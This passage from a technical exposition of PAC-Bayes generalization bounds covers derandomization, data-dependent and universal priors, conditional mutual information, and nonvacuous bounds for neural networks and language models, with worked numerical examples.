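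- They quantize the network, which means rounding its weights to a limited set of values. This makes the class countable, and the bound for a single hypothesis applies. Coarser rounding shortens the description but also tends to cause more errors.

In both cases, the guarantee is for the noisy or rounded network, which may predict differently from the original.

### What the theorem certifies

The theorem limits the average risk of the hypotheses that Q produces, but doesn't determine how the risk varies among them. If the average is 10%, every hypothesis could have a risk of 10%, or one tenth of them could be wrong on every email and the rest perfect. By Markov's inequality, hypotheses that do no better than a coin flip can make up at most a fifth of Q in this case.

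The randomized predictor is also awkward to use, because it may give different answers to the same question. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer. Derandomization converts the guarantee into one for a fixed predictor, and how much the guarantee weakens depends on which fixed predictor the developer wants.

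**One draw from Q.** The developer can draw a hypothesis once and keep it. Alquier proves that, for any rule that turns samples into posteriors, the drawn hypothesis satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + λ/(8n) + (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

The probability now covers both the sample and the draw. The log density ratio at the drawn hypothesis replaces its average, the KL divergence. If Q is a restricted prior, this ratio is always ln(1/μ), so the complexity term does not change. The drawn network still contains the noise, and the developer can no longer compare all posteriors after seeing the sample, because this bound applies to one fixed rule for producing Q. Such bounds are called disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds, and *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) traces them to work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret in 2007.

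**A majority vote.** The developer can let all hypotheses vote with their weights under Q. Whenever the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the total weight are wrong, so the risk of the vote is at most 2R(Q). A guarantee of 14% for the randomized predictor becomes 28% for the vote. This is pessimistic, because the errors of different hypotheses often cancel and the vote then does better than its average member. Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation for any fixed classifier h:

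R(h) = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the average error rate of Q on the examples h gets right, and b is its average error rate on those h gets wrong. For a majority vote, a is at least 0 and b is at least 1/2, which gives the factor of 2. Larger lower limits on a and b tighten the bound on h's error. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.6, for instance, the 14% becomes 16%. In their experiments, the method improved on standard bounds for single classifiers by up to a factor of 2, but the resulting classifiers were sometimes less accurate.

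Most developers want to deploy the trained network without noise, using the mean of Q as its weights. A bound on the average risk under Q also holds for this network if the loss is convex in the weights, by Jensen's inequality, but a neural network's loss is not. A common alternative counts a training example as correct only if the network scores the right label above the others by a margin large enough that the noise would not change the prediction. This raises the empirical risk in the bound.

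Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, identify the exact penalty for applying a PAC-Bayes bound to the central network instead of the average under Q. The penalty is the central network's loss minus the average loss under Q, measured on the data distribution, minus the same difference measured on the sample. For smooth losses, they bound it by terms that measure how sharply the network's outputs change with its weights, and these terms vanish as the sample grows. The zero-one loss jumps between 0 and 1, so their result does not apply to it directly.

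### Description length and marginal likelihood

For a point mass on a countable class, the KL divergence is the hypothesis's code length, up to conversion between bits and nats. Minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound therefore extends the minimum description length principle to continuous priors and randomized predictors. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland stress in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that "simplicity" here can mean any preference, since every prior yields a code.

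The linear form is also connected to the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the sample averaged over the prior and a standard criterion for comparing models in Bayesian statistics. By the equality case of the change of measure, the smallest possible value of R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ is

−(1/λ)·ln E_P[exp(−λR̂(h))]

If λ = n and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that h assigns to an example, the average in this formula is the marginal likelihood, so a higher marginal likelihood means a lower minimum. This loss is unbounded, so the proof above does not cover it. For a bounded loss, λ = n is a poor choice in large samples, because the term λ/(8n) stays at 1/8 as n grows.

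Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, show how much this can matter. They study a rule that chooses Q to minimize

n·H(R̂(Q)) + w·KL(Q‖P)

with both terms in bits. H is the binary entropy, so the first term is roughly the number of bits needed to record which training labels the predictor gets wrong. The weight w = 1 gives a total description length. They prove that it also corresponds to a Bayesian procedure that assumes randomly flipped labels, estimates the rate of flips by maximizing the marginal likelihood, and then computes the posterior.

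With w = 1, the rule can overfit even in the limit of infinite data. Suppose the prior favours a hypothesis with a risk of 10%. Recording its errors takes about 0.47 bits per example. A hypothesis with a risk just under 28% fits all n examples by luck with probability about 2^(−0.47n). If there are enough such hypotheses and they err independently, one with a code length of about 0.47n bits is likely to fit perfectly. Its total description is slightly shorter than that of the 10% hypothesis, so the rule picks it despite its much higher risk.

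The PAC-Bayes theorem remains true in this example. In large samples, the kl form gives a bound of about 28% for the hypothesis that fits by luck, which matches that hypothesis's actual risk, while the bound for the good hypothesis approaches 10%. A developer who minimized the bound itself would therefore choose the good hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues prove that their rule also reaches the lower risk if w grows with the sample size, but more slowly than n/ln n, and that growth of about √n is best. Catoni's linear form leads to the same rate. When its objective is multiplied by n, the KL divergence has a weight of n/λ, and the best λ for a fixed KL divergence is proportional to √n, so the weight is too.

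## How the prior is chosen and what it may depend on

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior independent of the sample, but how tight it is depends on how close the prior is to the posterior. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, and the prior and posterior are both normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight. The KL divergence is then the squared distance between their centres divided by 0.02. If each trained weight lies 0.01 from the centre of the prior, the divergence is 50 nats, and the correction for 60,000 examples is 0.022. At a distance of 0.1 per weight, the divergence is 5,000 nats and the correction is 0.20. At a distance of 1, the divergence is 500,000 nats and the bound is vacuous.

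### The best prior for a given algorithm

In 2003, Langford and Blum proposed choosing the prior that makes the bound smallest on average over samples. Let Q_S be the posterior that the algorithm learns from the sample S, and let W be a hypothesis drawn from Q_S. The average posterior Q̄ = E[Q_S] is the distribution of W when the sample is random too. For any prior P,

ln(Q_S(W)/P(W)) = ln(Q_S(W)/Q̄(W)) + ln(Q̄(W)/P(W))

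Now average both sides over W and S. The left side becomes the expected KL divergence. The last term becomes KL(Q̄‖P), because W has the distribution Q̄ overall. The remaining term is the average of KL(Q_S‖Q̄), which is the definition of the mutual information I(W;S), a measure of how much the learned hypothesis reveals about the sample. Therefore

E[KL(Q_S‖P)] = I(W;S) + KL(Q̄‖P)

Only the last term depends on P, and it is zero when P = Q̄. The average posterior Q̄ is therefore the prior that minimizes the expected divergence, and the minimum is I(W;S). Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) call Q̄ the oracle prior in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. For a fixed λ, Q̄ also minimizes the expected value of Catoni's linear form. The square-root form is a concave function of the divergence, so Q̄ minimizes only an upper limit on its expected value.

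For example, suppose a deterministic algorithm always returns one of 1,000 filters, and each is equally likely. The best prior is the average posterior, which is uniform here, so the KL term is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the algorithm instead returns the same filter for 90% of samples and returns the other 999 equally often on the rest, the best prior gives that filter a probability of 0.9. The KL term is then 0.1 nats for 90% of samples and 9.2 nats for the others, which averages to 1.0 nats.

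### Hedging between priors

A developer who cannot decide between several priors can mix them. Let P be the equal mixture of K candidates P₁, …, P_K, all chosen before seeing the sample. Every hypothesis has at least 1/K of the probability under P that it has under any one candidate, so for each k

KL(Q‖P) ≤ KL(Q‖P_k) + ln K

The mixture is thus almost as good as the best candidate, even though the developer does not know in advance which is best. Mixing 1,000 candidates adds 6.9 nats, and mixing a million adds 13.8. In the earlier case with 6,931 nats and 60,000 examples, an extra 6.9 nats would raise the correction by about 0.0001.

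This works well for choosing a few settings, such as the width of a normal prior, but not for choosing its centre. With ten candidate positions for each of a million weights, the list has 10^1,000,000 entries, and the penalty for the hedge is 2.3 million nats.

### Generic priors and the true distribution

The simplest priors use no data. For a neural network, a common choice is a normal distribution around the random initial weights, which are independent of the sample. The KL divergence then grows with the squared distance that training moves the weights. Awasthi, Kale and colleagues note in *PAC-Bayes Learning Bounds for Sample-Dependent Priors* that this distance can be large in most realistic settings.

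A prior may also depend on the data distribution D. The proof allows this because D is fixed and only the sample is random. Examples are the average posterior and the prior that Suzuki and Wang build from D for their bound on histograms of training sets. Bounds with these priors are valid, but a developer cannot compute them because D is unknown. They are useful for proving that an algorithm generalizes under stated assumptions, or for finding the limits of the method.

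### Held-out data

Part of the data can be used in place of the unknown distribution. The developer builds the prior from m of the n examples and computes the empirical risk in the bound on the other n − m. The learning algorithm may still train on all n, since only the prior has to be independent of the examples in the bound. The complexity term is then divided by n − m instead of n, so using half the data for the prior tightens the bound, roughly, if it reduces the KL divergence by more than half.

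Dziugaite and colleagues proved that a prior that depends on part of the sample can beat even the oracle prior, which uses full knowledge of D but none of the sample. In their example, a linear classifier learns from 100 examples in a single pass. A few input dimensions carry the signal and a great many carry only noise. The step size for the tth example is 1/t, so the noise it leaves in the final weights has variance proportional to 1/t², and the first 24 examples contribute 98% of the total. A prior that does not depend on those examples cannot predict where the weights will end up, and the bound is provably vacuous even with the oracle prior. With the best prior given those 24 examples, the bound on the error is about 0.15.

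They then tested the idea on neural networks, using the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The design had three steps:

- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, trained a network on the full training set. The posterior was a normal distribution centred on the final weights.
- A second run started from the same initial weights but used only the first fraction α of the examples that the full run had processed, in the same order. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the weights from this run.
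- The bound used only the remaining examples.

The two runs share their first steps, so their final weights are much more similar than those of two independent runs. In all three combinations of network and data set, the best bound came from an α above zero. The best bound on MNIST was about 11%, while the best previously published bound, by Zhou and colleagues, was 46%. Training to a lower training error made the bound looser, which suggests that the extra steps moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

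In another experiment, they trained the posterior by minimizing the bound, with a prior learned from part of the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the resulting randomized network had an error of about 20% and a guarantee of about 23%. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave an error of about 16%.

A plain test set would give a tighter bound. With 5,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a correction of 0.017, so a network with a 16% error on those images has a risk below 18% at 95% confidence. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge this, but their aim was to explain why SGD generalizes, which a test set cannot do. Their experiment offers a partial explanation. An early part of the data largely determines the final weights, so the later examples have little chance to cause overfitting. The experiment does not explain why SGD finds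 a good region of weight space when run on the early part.

### Priors from the whole sample

Developers often pre-train a network and then fine-tune it on the same data, and a prior centred on the pre-trained weights would depend on the entire sample. For such a prior, the proof of the linear form fails at one step, where it swaps the average over samples with the average over the prior. Rivasplata and colleagues point out that all the other steps still hold. The proof therefore only needs another way to bound the exponential moment.

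One way uses differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists developed to protect personal data. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε. Its output therefore reveals little about any single example. Dziugaite and Roy proved in 2018 that the prior may depend on the whole sample if a procedure of this kind chooses it. In the version that Rivasplata and colleagues give, the kl form stays the same except for an addition to the complexity term of

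ln 2 + nε²/2 + ε·√( (n/2)·ln(4/δ) )

For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this adds 7.3 nats at ε = 0.01, 337 nats at ε = 0.1, and about 30,400 nats at ε = 1. The last figure is about half a nat per example, which alone raises the square-root correction to 0.5. To keep this term small, the prior must depend very little on any individual example, which limits how closely it can fit the sample.

Awasthi and colleagues study priors computed deterministically from the sample. If replacing one example changes the prior probability of any hypothesis by a factor of at most e^ε, their simplest bound adds a term of order ε to the squared correction, so the correction vanishes as the sample grows only if ε goes to zero.

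Rivasplata and colleagues derive a bound for one specific prior of this type, with a density proportional to exp(−γR̂(h)) relative to some fixed distribution. This is the formula of the Gibbs posterior. If the algorithm also uses it as the posterior, the KL divergence is zero and the gap satisfies

R(Q) − R̂(Q) ≤ (1/√n) · [ 2 + 4γ/√n + ln((1 + √e)/δ) ]

With 60,000 examples and γ = √n, or about 245, the gap is at most 0.041. Raising γ to 6,000 concentrates the distribution more strongly on hypotheses with low training error, but the bound on the gap rises to 0.42. Although the divergence has vanished, the dependence on the sample still loosens the bound through the term with γ.

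### Successive batches

In *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize held-out priors because the sample size in the bound counts only the examples not used to train the prior. The bound does not account for whether the prior was trained on ten examples or ten thousand, and a developer who updates the prior in several rounds gets a guarantee based only on the last batch.

Their solution splits the risk of the posterior Q into two parts, using the prior P and a number γ between 0 and 1:

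R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P)] + γR(P)

The bracketed term is the amount by which Q's risk exceeds a scaled-down version of the prior's risk. A PAC-Bayes bound with prior P limits this excess, using examples that were not used to construct P. R(P) is the same kind of quantity as R(Q), so a second PAC-Bayes bound can limit it, with P as the posterior and an earlier distribution as the prior. A posterior may depend on the examples in its bound, so the second bound can use all the data. With three batches, the procedure is as follows.

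| Distribution | Built from batches | Prior in its bound | Batches in its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 1 | P₀, independent of all data | 1, 2 and 3 |
| P₂ | 1 and 2 | P₁ | 2 and 3 |
| P₃, the final posterior | 1, 2 and 3 | P₂ | 3 |

Suppose the first bound shows that the risk of P₁ is at most 12%, and the second shows that the risk of P₂ is at most half the risk of P₁ plus 3 percentage points. Then the risk of P₂ is at most 9%. The developer must fix each γ without looking at the batches used in that step's bound.

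The gain comes from using the small last batch to estimate only the difference between the losses of P₂ and P₃. If P₂ and P₃ make mostly the same mistakes, this difference varies less than the losses themselves, and a few examples are enough. The difference can take more than two values, so Wu and colleagues had to extend the kl form, which is tight only for losses of 0 and 1. In their experiments, the recursive bound was considerably tighter than those from earlier methods.

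### A shuffled double sample

A prior can also depend on every training example, as long as it does not depend on which examples were chosen for training. For example, the developer can draw n pairs of emails and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which email goes into the training set. The other n emails form a "ghost sample". The prior may depend on all the pairs but not on the coin flips. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced ghost samples into learning theory in 1971, and Catoni and Audibert later used them for PAC-Bayes priors.

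The earlier proof still works if we treat the pairs as fixed and the coin flips as the only source of randomness. For a fixed hypothesis, the error on the ghost sample minus the training error is an average of n terms, each +d or −d with equal probability, where d is the difference between the losses on the two emails of a pair. Because d is at most 1, the exponential moment of this average is at most exp(λ²/(2n)). The prior does not depend on the coin flips, so we can again swap the order of the averages. Finally, averaging over the ghost sample replaces the ghost error with the risk.

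Let C be the complexity term plus ln(1/δ). With the best λ, the correction is √(2C/n), which is twice the correction of √(C/(2n)) in the ordinary linear form. In return, the prior can be much better informed. All n training examples remain in the empirical risk, unlike when the prior is learned from held-out data.

Suppose a spam filter marks an email as spam if its fraction of capital letters is at least a threshold t. There are infinitely many thresholds, but if 2n emails are sorted by this fraction, each threshold marks the top k emails as spam for some k from 0 to 2n. The thresholds therefore produce at most 2n + 1 different labellings of these emails.

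Suppose the algorithm sets t to the smallest fraction among the spam emails in the training set, or marks nothing as spam if the training set has no spam. The algorithm then either uses the fraction of one of the 2n emails as its threshold or sets no threshold. A uniform prior over these 2n + 1 possibilities gives a complexity term of ln(2n + 1), regardless of the coin flips and the data distribution. The developer doesn't need to draw a ghost sample, because the bound is the same for every ghost sample. For 10,000 training emails, the complexity term is 9.9 nats and the correction is 0.051.

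The number of thresholds the prior must cover depends on the details of the algorithm. A filter that puts t halfway between two training emails can produce about 200 million different thresholds from the same 20,000 emails, which raises the ln(1/P(h)) term for a uniform prior to 19 nats. A contrived algorithm could even encode the whole training set in the later decimal places of t without changing any prediction on the sample.

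Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, extend the result to every class with a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1, because no threshold marks the lower of two emails as spam and the higher as genuine. The three authors prove that every class with finite d has an algorithm that minimizes the training error and has a complexity term of at most d·ln(2n).

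### Where ordinary PAC-Bayes fails

Without the double sample, the PAC-Bayes theorem cannot explain why thresholds are learnable. Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, consider thresholds on the natural numbers and labels that some threshold fits perfectly. Any algorithm that fits the sample needs fewer than 50 examples to reach a risk below 1/4 with 99% confidence. They prove that for every learning algorithm, sample size and number N, there is a data distribution such that, for any prior P, with probability at least 1/16, either KL(Q_S‖P) is greater than N or the risk of Q_S is greater than 1/4. This holds even if the prior depends on the data distribution.

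For the filter that uses the smallest spam value, the reason follows from the identity for the expected divergence. Suppose the inputs are uniform over M values, with the true threshold in the middle. The learned threshold is above the true one by about M/n on average, and its exact position varies from sample to sample. Its mutual information with the sample is about 1 + ln(M/n) nats, which grows without limit as M grows. Only about 1/n of new emails fall between the two thresholds, so the risk stays low. The expected divergence therefore includes information about the threshold's exact position, which hardly affects the predictions.

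An algorithm could avoid this penalty by rounding to a coarse grid of thresholds. If the developer knows the input distribution, a grid of a few hundred suitable thresholds is accurate enough, and the penalty is only about 6 nats. No single distribution is therefore hard for all algorithms, so Livni and Moran have to construct a separate one for each algorithm. They use Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics that studies the regular patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure.

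The first step of the proof is to find a large set of numbers on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the training points, not their values. The hard distribution is uniform on this set, with the true threshold in the middle. A successful algorithm must predict mostly "genuine" at the low end and mostly "spam" at the high end, so its probability of predicting "spam" must jump at some training point. If that point moves without changing the order, the jump moves with it. The point's position can therefore be determined from the posterior. There are a huge number of possible positions, and no single prior can be close to the posteriors for all of them.

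The method comes from *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018), which proves that no differentially private algorithm can learn thresholds over the natural numbers. A private algorithm must not reveal any training point, and one bad sample is enough to show a violation. But a PAC-Bayes bound only has to be small for typical samples, so Livni and Moran needed a harder version of the argument.

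The theorem has limited consequences in practice, because every class on a computer is finite. A 64-bit format allows at most 2^64 thresholds, so the finite-class bound has a complexity term of 44 nats. For 10,000 emails, its correction is 0.049, slightly smaller than the 0.051 from the double sample. Livni and Moran call the mild dependence on the size of the domain perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They prove only that the required sample size grows at least as fast as the iterated logarithm of the domain size, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1 or less. For 2^64 values, that number is 5.

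### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, trace the problem to how ordinary mutual information measures information. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, a single point has infinitely many digits, so an algorithm that outputs one training point has infinite mutual information with its sample, even though outputting that point does not harm generalization.

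Conditional mutual information (CMI) replaces I(W;S) with I(W;U|Z), where Z is the set of 2n paired points and U is the list of n coin flips that choose the training point from each pair. CMI measures how well someone who knows all the pairs could tell from the trained model W which points it was trained on. Each coin flip contains one bit, so publishing one training point adds at most one bit to the CMI, and the CMI is at most n bits. An algorithm that reveals its whole training set reaches this maximum.

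The earlier identity also holds with the pairs fixed and the average taken over the coin flips. The best double-sample prior is therefore the average of the posteriors over all 2^n ways to choose the training set, and its expected cost is the CMI. For a loss in [0, 1], Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the average gap is at most √(2·CMI/n). They also prove

E[R] ≤ 2·E[R̂] + 3·CMI/n

which is better when the training error is near zero. For the threshold filter with 10,000 emails and perfectly separable labels, it limits the expected risk to 0.3%. They also construct a threshold learner whose CMI stays below a constant for all sample sizes.

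These bounds hold on average over samples, so a small bound does not rule out rare failures. An algorithm that memorizes its whole sample once in a thousand runs, and otherwise returns a fixed hypothesis, has a CMI of about n/1,000 bits. For 10,000 examples, this is about 7 nats, less than the limit of 9.9 nats for the threshold filter. Grünwald and colleagues give a version that holds with high probability and uses the KL divergence for the actual training sample, averaged over possible ghost samples. For thresholds, this divergence is at most ln(2n + 1) for every sample, which rules out rare failures of this kind.

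The data-dependent priors described so far are all distributions over hypotheses, which for a neural network usually means over its weights. Held-out examples or earlier batches can move the prior's centre closer to the final weights, but the complexity term still compares two distributions over weights. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1, each final weight that is 0.1 from the prior's centre adds half a nat, whether that centre came from data or from a random initialization.

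### Can any prior be justified in general?

No-free-lunch theorems show that no prior makes the bound small on all problems. Suzuki and Wang prove one for their own setting. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with functions that map the integers 0 to 18 to integers in the same range. Suppose someone observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and wants to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and the 19 possible values of f(0) occur equally often among them. Under a uniform prior over all functions, the observations therefore provide no information about f(0).

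Two functions fit all three observations: f(x) = x, which most people would guess and which predicts 0, and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with the remainder taken after division by 19, which predicts 9. The linear functions form a class of 361 members, as do the functions that start with x³ − 4x² and end in any linear term. Both classes have the same complexity term, ln 361 or 5.9 nats, so the finite-class bound favours neither if the developer chooses the class in advance. The bound prevents overfitting in both, but the developer can tell only from experience with the problem which class contains a function with a low training error.

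Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of linear functions does not by itself justify a prior that favors them. Learning from past problems which prior to use is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies. In their example from evolution, each creature in a large population computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right answer to that day's input. If the initial population is uniform over all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth day, because selection can only strengthen a preference that the initial population already had.

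Their own proposal is Solomonoff induction, which hedges over all computer programs by using the Solomonoff prior. If a c-bit program describes another prior, the Solomonoff prior is at most about c·ln 2 nats worse. This penalty, like the one for switching between programming languages, does not grow with the sample but can matter when the sample is small.

To reduce the constant, Ebtekar and colleagues measure program length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner can already access. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command retrieves it on a computer with internet access. The prior then gives more weight to predictors that are easy to specify with the available information, rather than to those that are simple in an absolute sense. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can outperform this prior only to the extent that that predictor's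 code already contains information about the data. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the vantage point could include textbooks, earlier data sets and pre-trained models, provided that none of them depends on the sample.

Hutter earlier advocated Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard" for induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues name McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as critics of this view. They also acknowledge that the choice of programming language remains a major problem, because for any finite length, some universal priors distribute probability arbitrarily over the sequences of that length. Two people who use universal priors based on different languages can therefore disagree completely about a finite data set. The vantage point replaces an arbitrary choice of language with a description of what the learner actually has, but it does not prove that what is accessible is more likely to be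 true.

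## Why a prior over parameters makes the bound grow with model size

If a network's weights are independent under both the prior and the posterior, the KL divergence between the two distributions is a sum with one term per weight. None of these terms is negative, so the bound's complexity term tends to grow with the network. A code that uses a fixed number of bits per weight has the same effect. Researchers disagree about whether every prior over parameters must behave this way.

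### Normal distributions over d weights

Suppose the prior gives each of d weights a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around its initial value, and the posterior gives it a normal distribution with standard deviation s around its trained value. Let w₀ be the vector of initial weights and w the vector of trained weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a formula in which every weight has its own s. If s is the same for all weights, it becomes

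KL(Q‖P) = d·ln(σ/s) + d·(s²/σ² − 1)/2 + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²)

The three terms have different sources:

- d·ln(σ/s) is the cost of precision. If the posterior is ten times narrower than the prior, each weight costs 2.3 nats.
- d·(s²/σ² − 1)/2 partly offsets that cost. It lies between −d/2 and 0 if the posterior is no wider than the prior.
- ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) is the cost of distance, where ‖w − w₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The earlier example with 10,000 weights had only this term, because s and σ were equal.

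The precision term and its offset are proportional to d. For s = σ/10 they add up to 1.81 nats per weight, so a network with a million weights has a divergence of at least 1.81 million nats, even if training leaves every weight where it started. With 60,000 examples, that divergence gives a correction of 3.9.

A narrower prior reduces the precision cost but increases the distance cost. The best compromise is σ² = s² + ‖w − w₀‖²/d, which gives

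KL(Q‖P) = (d/2)·ln(1 + ‖w − w₀‖²/(d·s²))

The developer doesn't know this σ in advance, but can come close to it by spreading the prior over a grid of widths, which adds a few nats to the complexity term.

How fast this expression grows depends on how far training moves the weights in larger networks. Suppose s = 0.01. If training moves each weight by about 0.01, the divergence is proportional to d, rising from 3,466 nats for 10,000 weights to 346,574 nats for a million. If instead the total distance ‖w − w₀‖ stays at 1 as the network grows, the divergence rises only from 3,466 to 4,975 nats over the same range, and it never exceeds ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²), or 5,000 nats.

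The normal prior therefore does not force the bound to grow in proportion to d. But to avoid that growth, a larger network has to move each weight less while tolerating the same noise per weight. This is hard because a unit that sums more noisy inputs usually has a noisier output.

### A fixed number of bits per weight

Rounding leads to a similar calculation. If a developer stores each of N weights with b bits, the description has bN bits, and the complexity term is

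ln(1/P(h)) = bN·ln 2

All descriptions have the same length, so the code is prefix-free. Each 4-bit weight adds 2.77 nats to the description length. With 60,000 examples, the square-root correction reaches 1 at about 43,000 weights.

The two calculations measure nearly the same thing. The 1.81 nats per weight in the normal example equal 2.6 bits, roughly the number needed to store a weight with that precision.

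### A bound per token for language models

The largest networks are language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The countable bound doesn't apply directly, because this loss has no upper limit and the tokens of a text are not independent.

One could treat whole documents as the independent examples, but there are too few of them. According to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Their own bound therefore counts tokens. For a training text x₁, …, x_D of D tokens, it limits

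R = (1/D) · Σ E[ −ln p(X_k | x₁, …, x_{k−1}) ]

The expectation is only over the token X_k, a fresh draw from the true distribution of what could follow x₁, …, x_{k−1}. The preceding text stays as it was in the training data. If that data contains the sentence "We had dinner at eight", the term for the last word is the model's average loss over everything that could have followed "We had dinner at". R is the average of these terms over all D positions. It does not measure the loss on new documents, whose contexts would also be new, or the quality of text the model generates.

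With this definition, the tokens need not be independent. For a model fixed in advance, the difference between the expected and the actual loss at each position has mean zero given the preceding text. The running total of these differences is called a martingale, and Hoeffding's inequality has versions for martingales. Finzi and colleagues prove one that accounts for the variance of the loss, then apply the union bound over all models, weighted by a prior, as in the countable bound.

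To limit the loss, they mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of V tokens. No token then has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). For a model with N weights of b bits each, the complexity per token is

C = (N/D)·b·ln 2 + (1/D)·ln(|K|/δ)

where |K| is the size of a grid used in the proof, 1,000 in their experiments. The term that contains it is negligible for billions of tokens. With probability at least 1 − δ,

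R ≤ R̂ + C·ln V + τ·√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

R̂ is the training loss of the original model, and R is the loss of the rounded and smoothed model. The quantization gap is the increase in training loss due to rounding, and √(2C) is the term that smoothing adds to the bound. The term τ measures how much the per-token loss varies around the value the model predicts.

Suppose a developer uses 4 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight. This is about the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, according to the "Chinchilla" scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Then

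C = 4 · 0.693 / 20 = 0.139 nats per token

For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, ln V is 10.8, so C·ln V is about 1.5 nats. The smoothing term adds 0.53 nats, and the guarantee applies to a model that mixes in about 12% uniform guessing. Finzi and colleagues give a typical training loss of around 2 nats, so the bound is a little over 4 nats. This is about twice the training loss, but it is nonvacuous because uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats.

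The number of weights affects C only through the ratio N/D:

| Weights | Training tokens | C | C·ln V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.139 | 1.5 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.139 | 1.5 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.39 | 15.0 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.014 | 0.15 |

C grows in proportion to N if the amount of data is fixed, but does not change if the data grow in proportion to N. With 20 billion tokens, the bound for a model with 10 billion weights is vacuous, because 15.0 nats is more than the loss of pure guessing.

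### Noisy weights, 2017

These calculations give every weight the same precision. Dziugaite and Roy instead optimized the precision of each weight separately. They trained fully connected networks on a two-class version of MNIST (digits 0–4 against 5–9) with 55,000 images. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the random initial weights. Starting from the trained weights, they used gradient descent to adjust the centre and width of each weight's posterior to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound.

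| Network | Weights | KL in nats | KL per weight | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.011 | 16.1% |
| One hidden layer of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.006 | 17.9% |
| Two hidden layers of 600 units | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.008 | 18.6% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.004 | 22.3% |
| One layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.43 | vacuous |

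The noisy networks trained on true labels had test errors of about 3.5%, so the bounds were loose. But as far as the two researchers knew, they were the first nonvacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more weights than examples. Doubling the width of the single hidden layer doubled the number of weights but raised the divergence by only 16%.

An average of 0.011 nats per weight means the posterior hardly differs from the prior for most weights. A weight that stays at its initial value and has a posterior 10% narrower than the prior already adds 0.010 nats to the divergence. Most weights in these networks can therefore take almost any value that is likely under the prior without changing the predictions much. With random labels, a network of practically the same size had to memorize the images, and the divergence was 39 times as large.

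With this method, the bound still grew with the size of the network, although the test error did not. The number of weights is thus a poor guide to the size of the complexity term.

### Compressed networks, 2018

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) instead shortens the description of the network. Standard compression software sets most weights to zero and rounds the rest to a few shared values. The description lists the positions of the remaining weights, the shared values, and which of those values each weight has. The prior gives shorter descriptions a higher probability, as in the countable bound. The paper also adds noise to the remaining weights, which reduces the complexity term further because their exact values do not matter.

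On MNIST, they removed all but 1.5% of the 431,000 weights of LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network. The compressed file was 8.1 kilobytes, and the noise lowered the effective size to 6.23 kilobytes, or about 0.59 nats for each of the 60,000 images. With zero training error, the kl form gives a bound of 1 − exp(−0.59), or 45%, close to the 46% they report.

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhou and colleagues compressed a small network trained on it to an effective 350 kilobytes and obtained an error bound of 96.5%. This is barely nonvacuous, since random guessing gives an error of 99.9%, and it is far above the network's training error of 35%. They chose a network designed to be small because the available software could not compress larger ones enough. For AlexNet and VGG-16, which have 61 and 128 million weights, the method gave only vacuous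 bounds.

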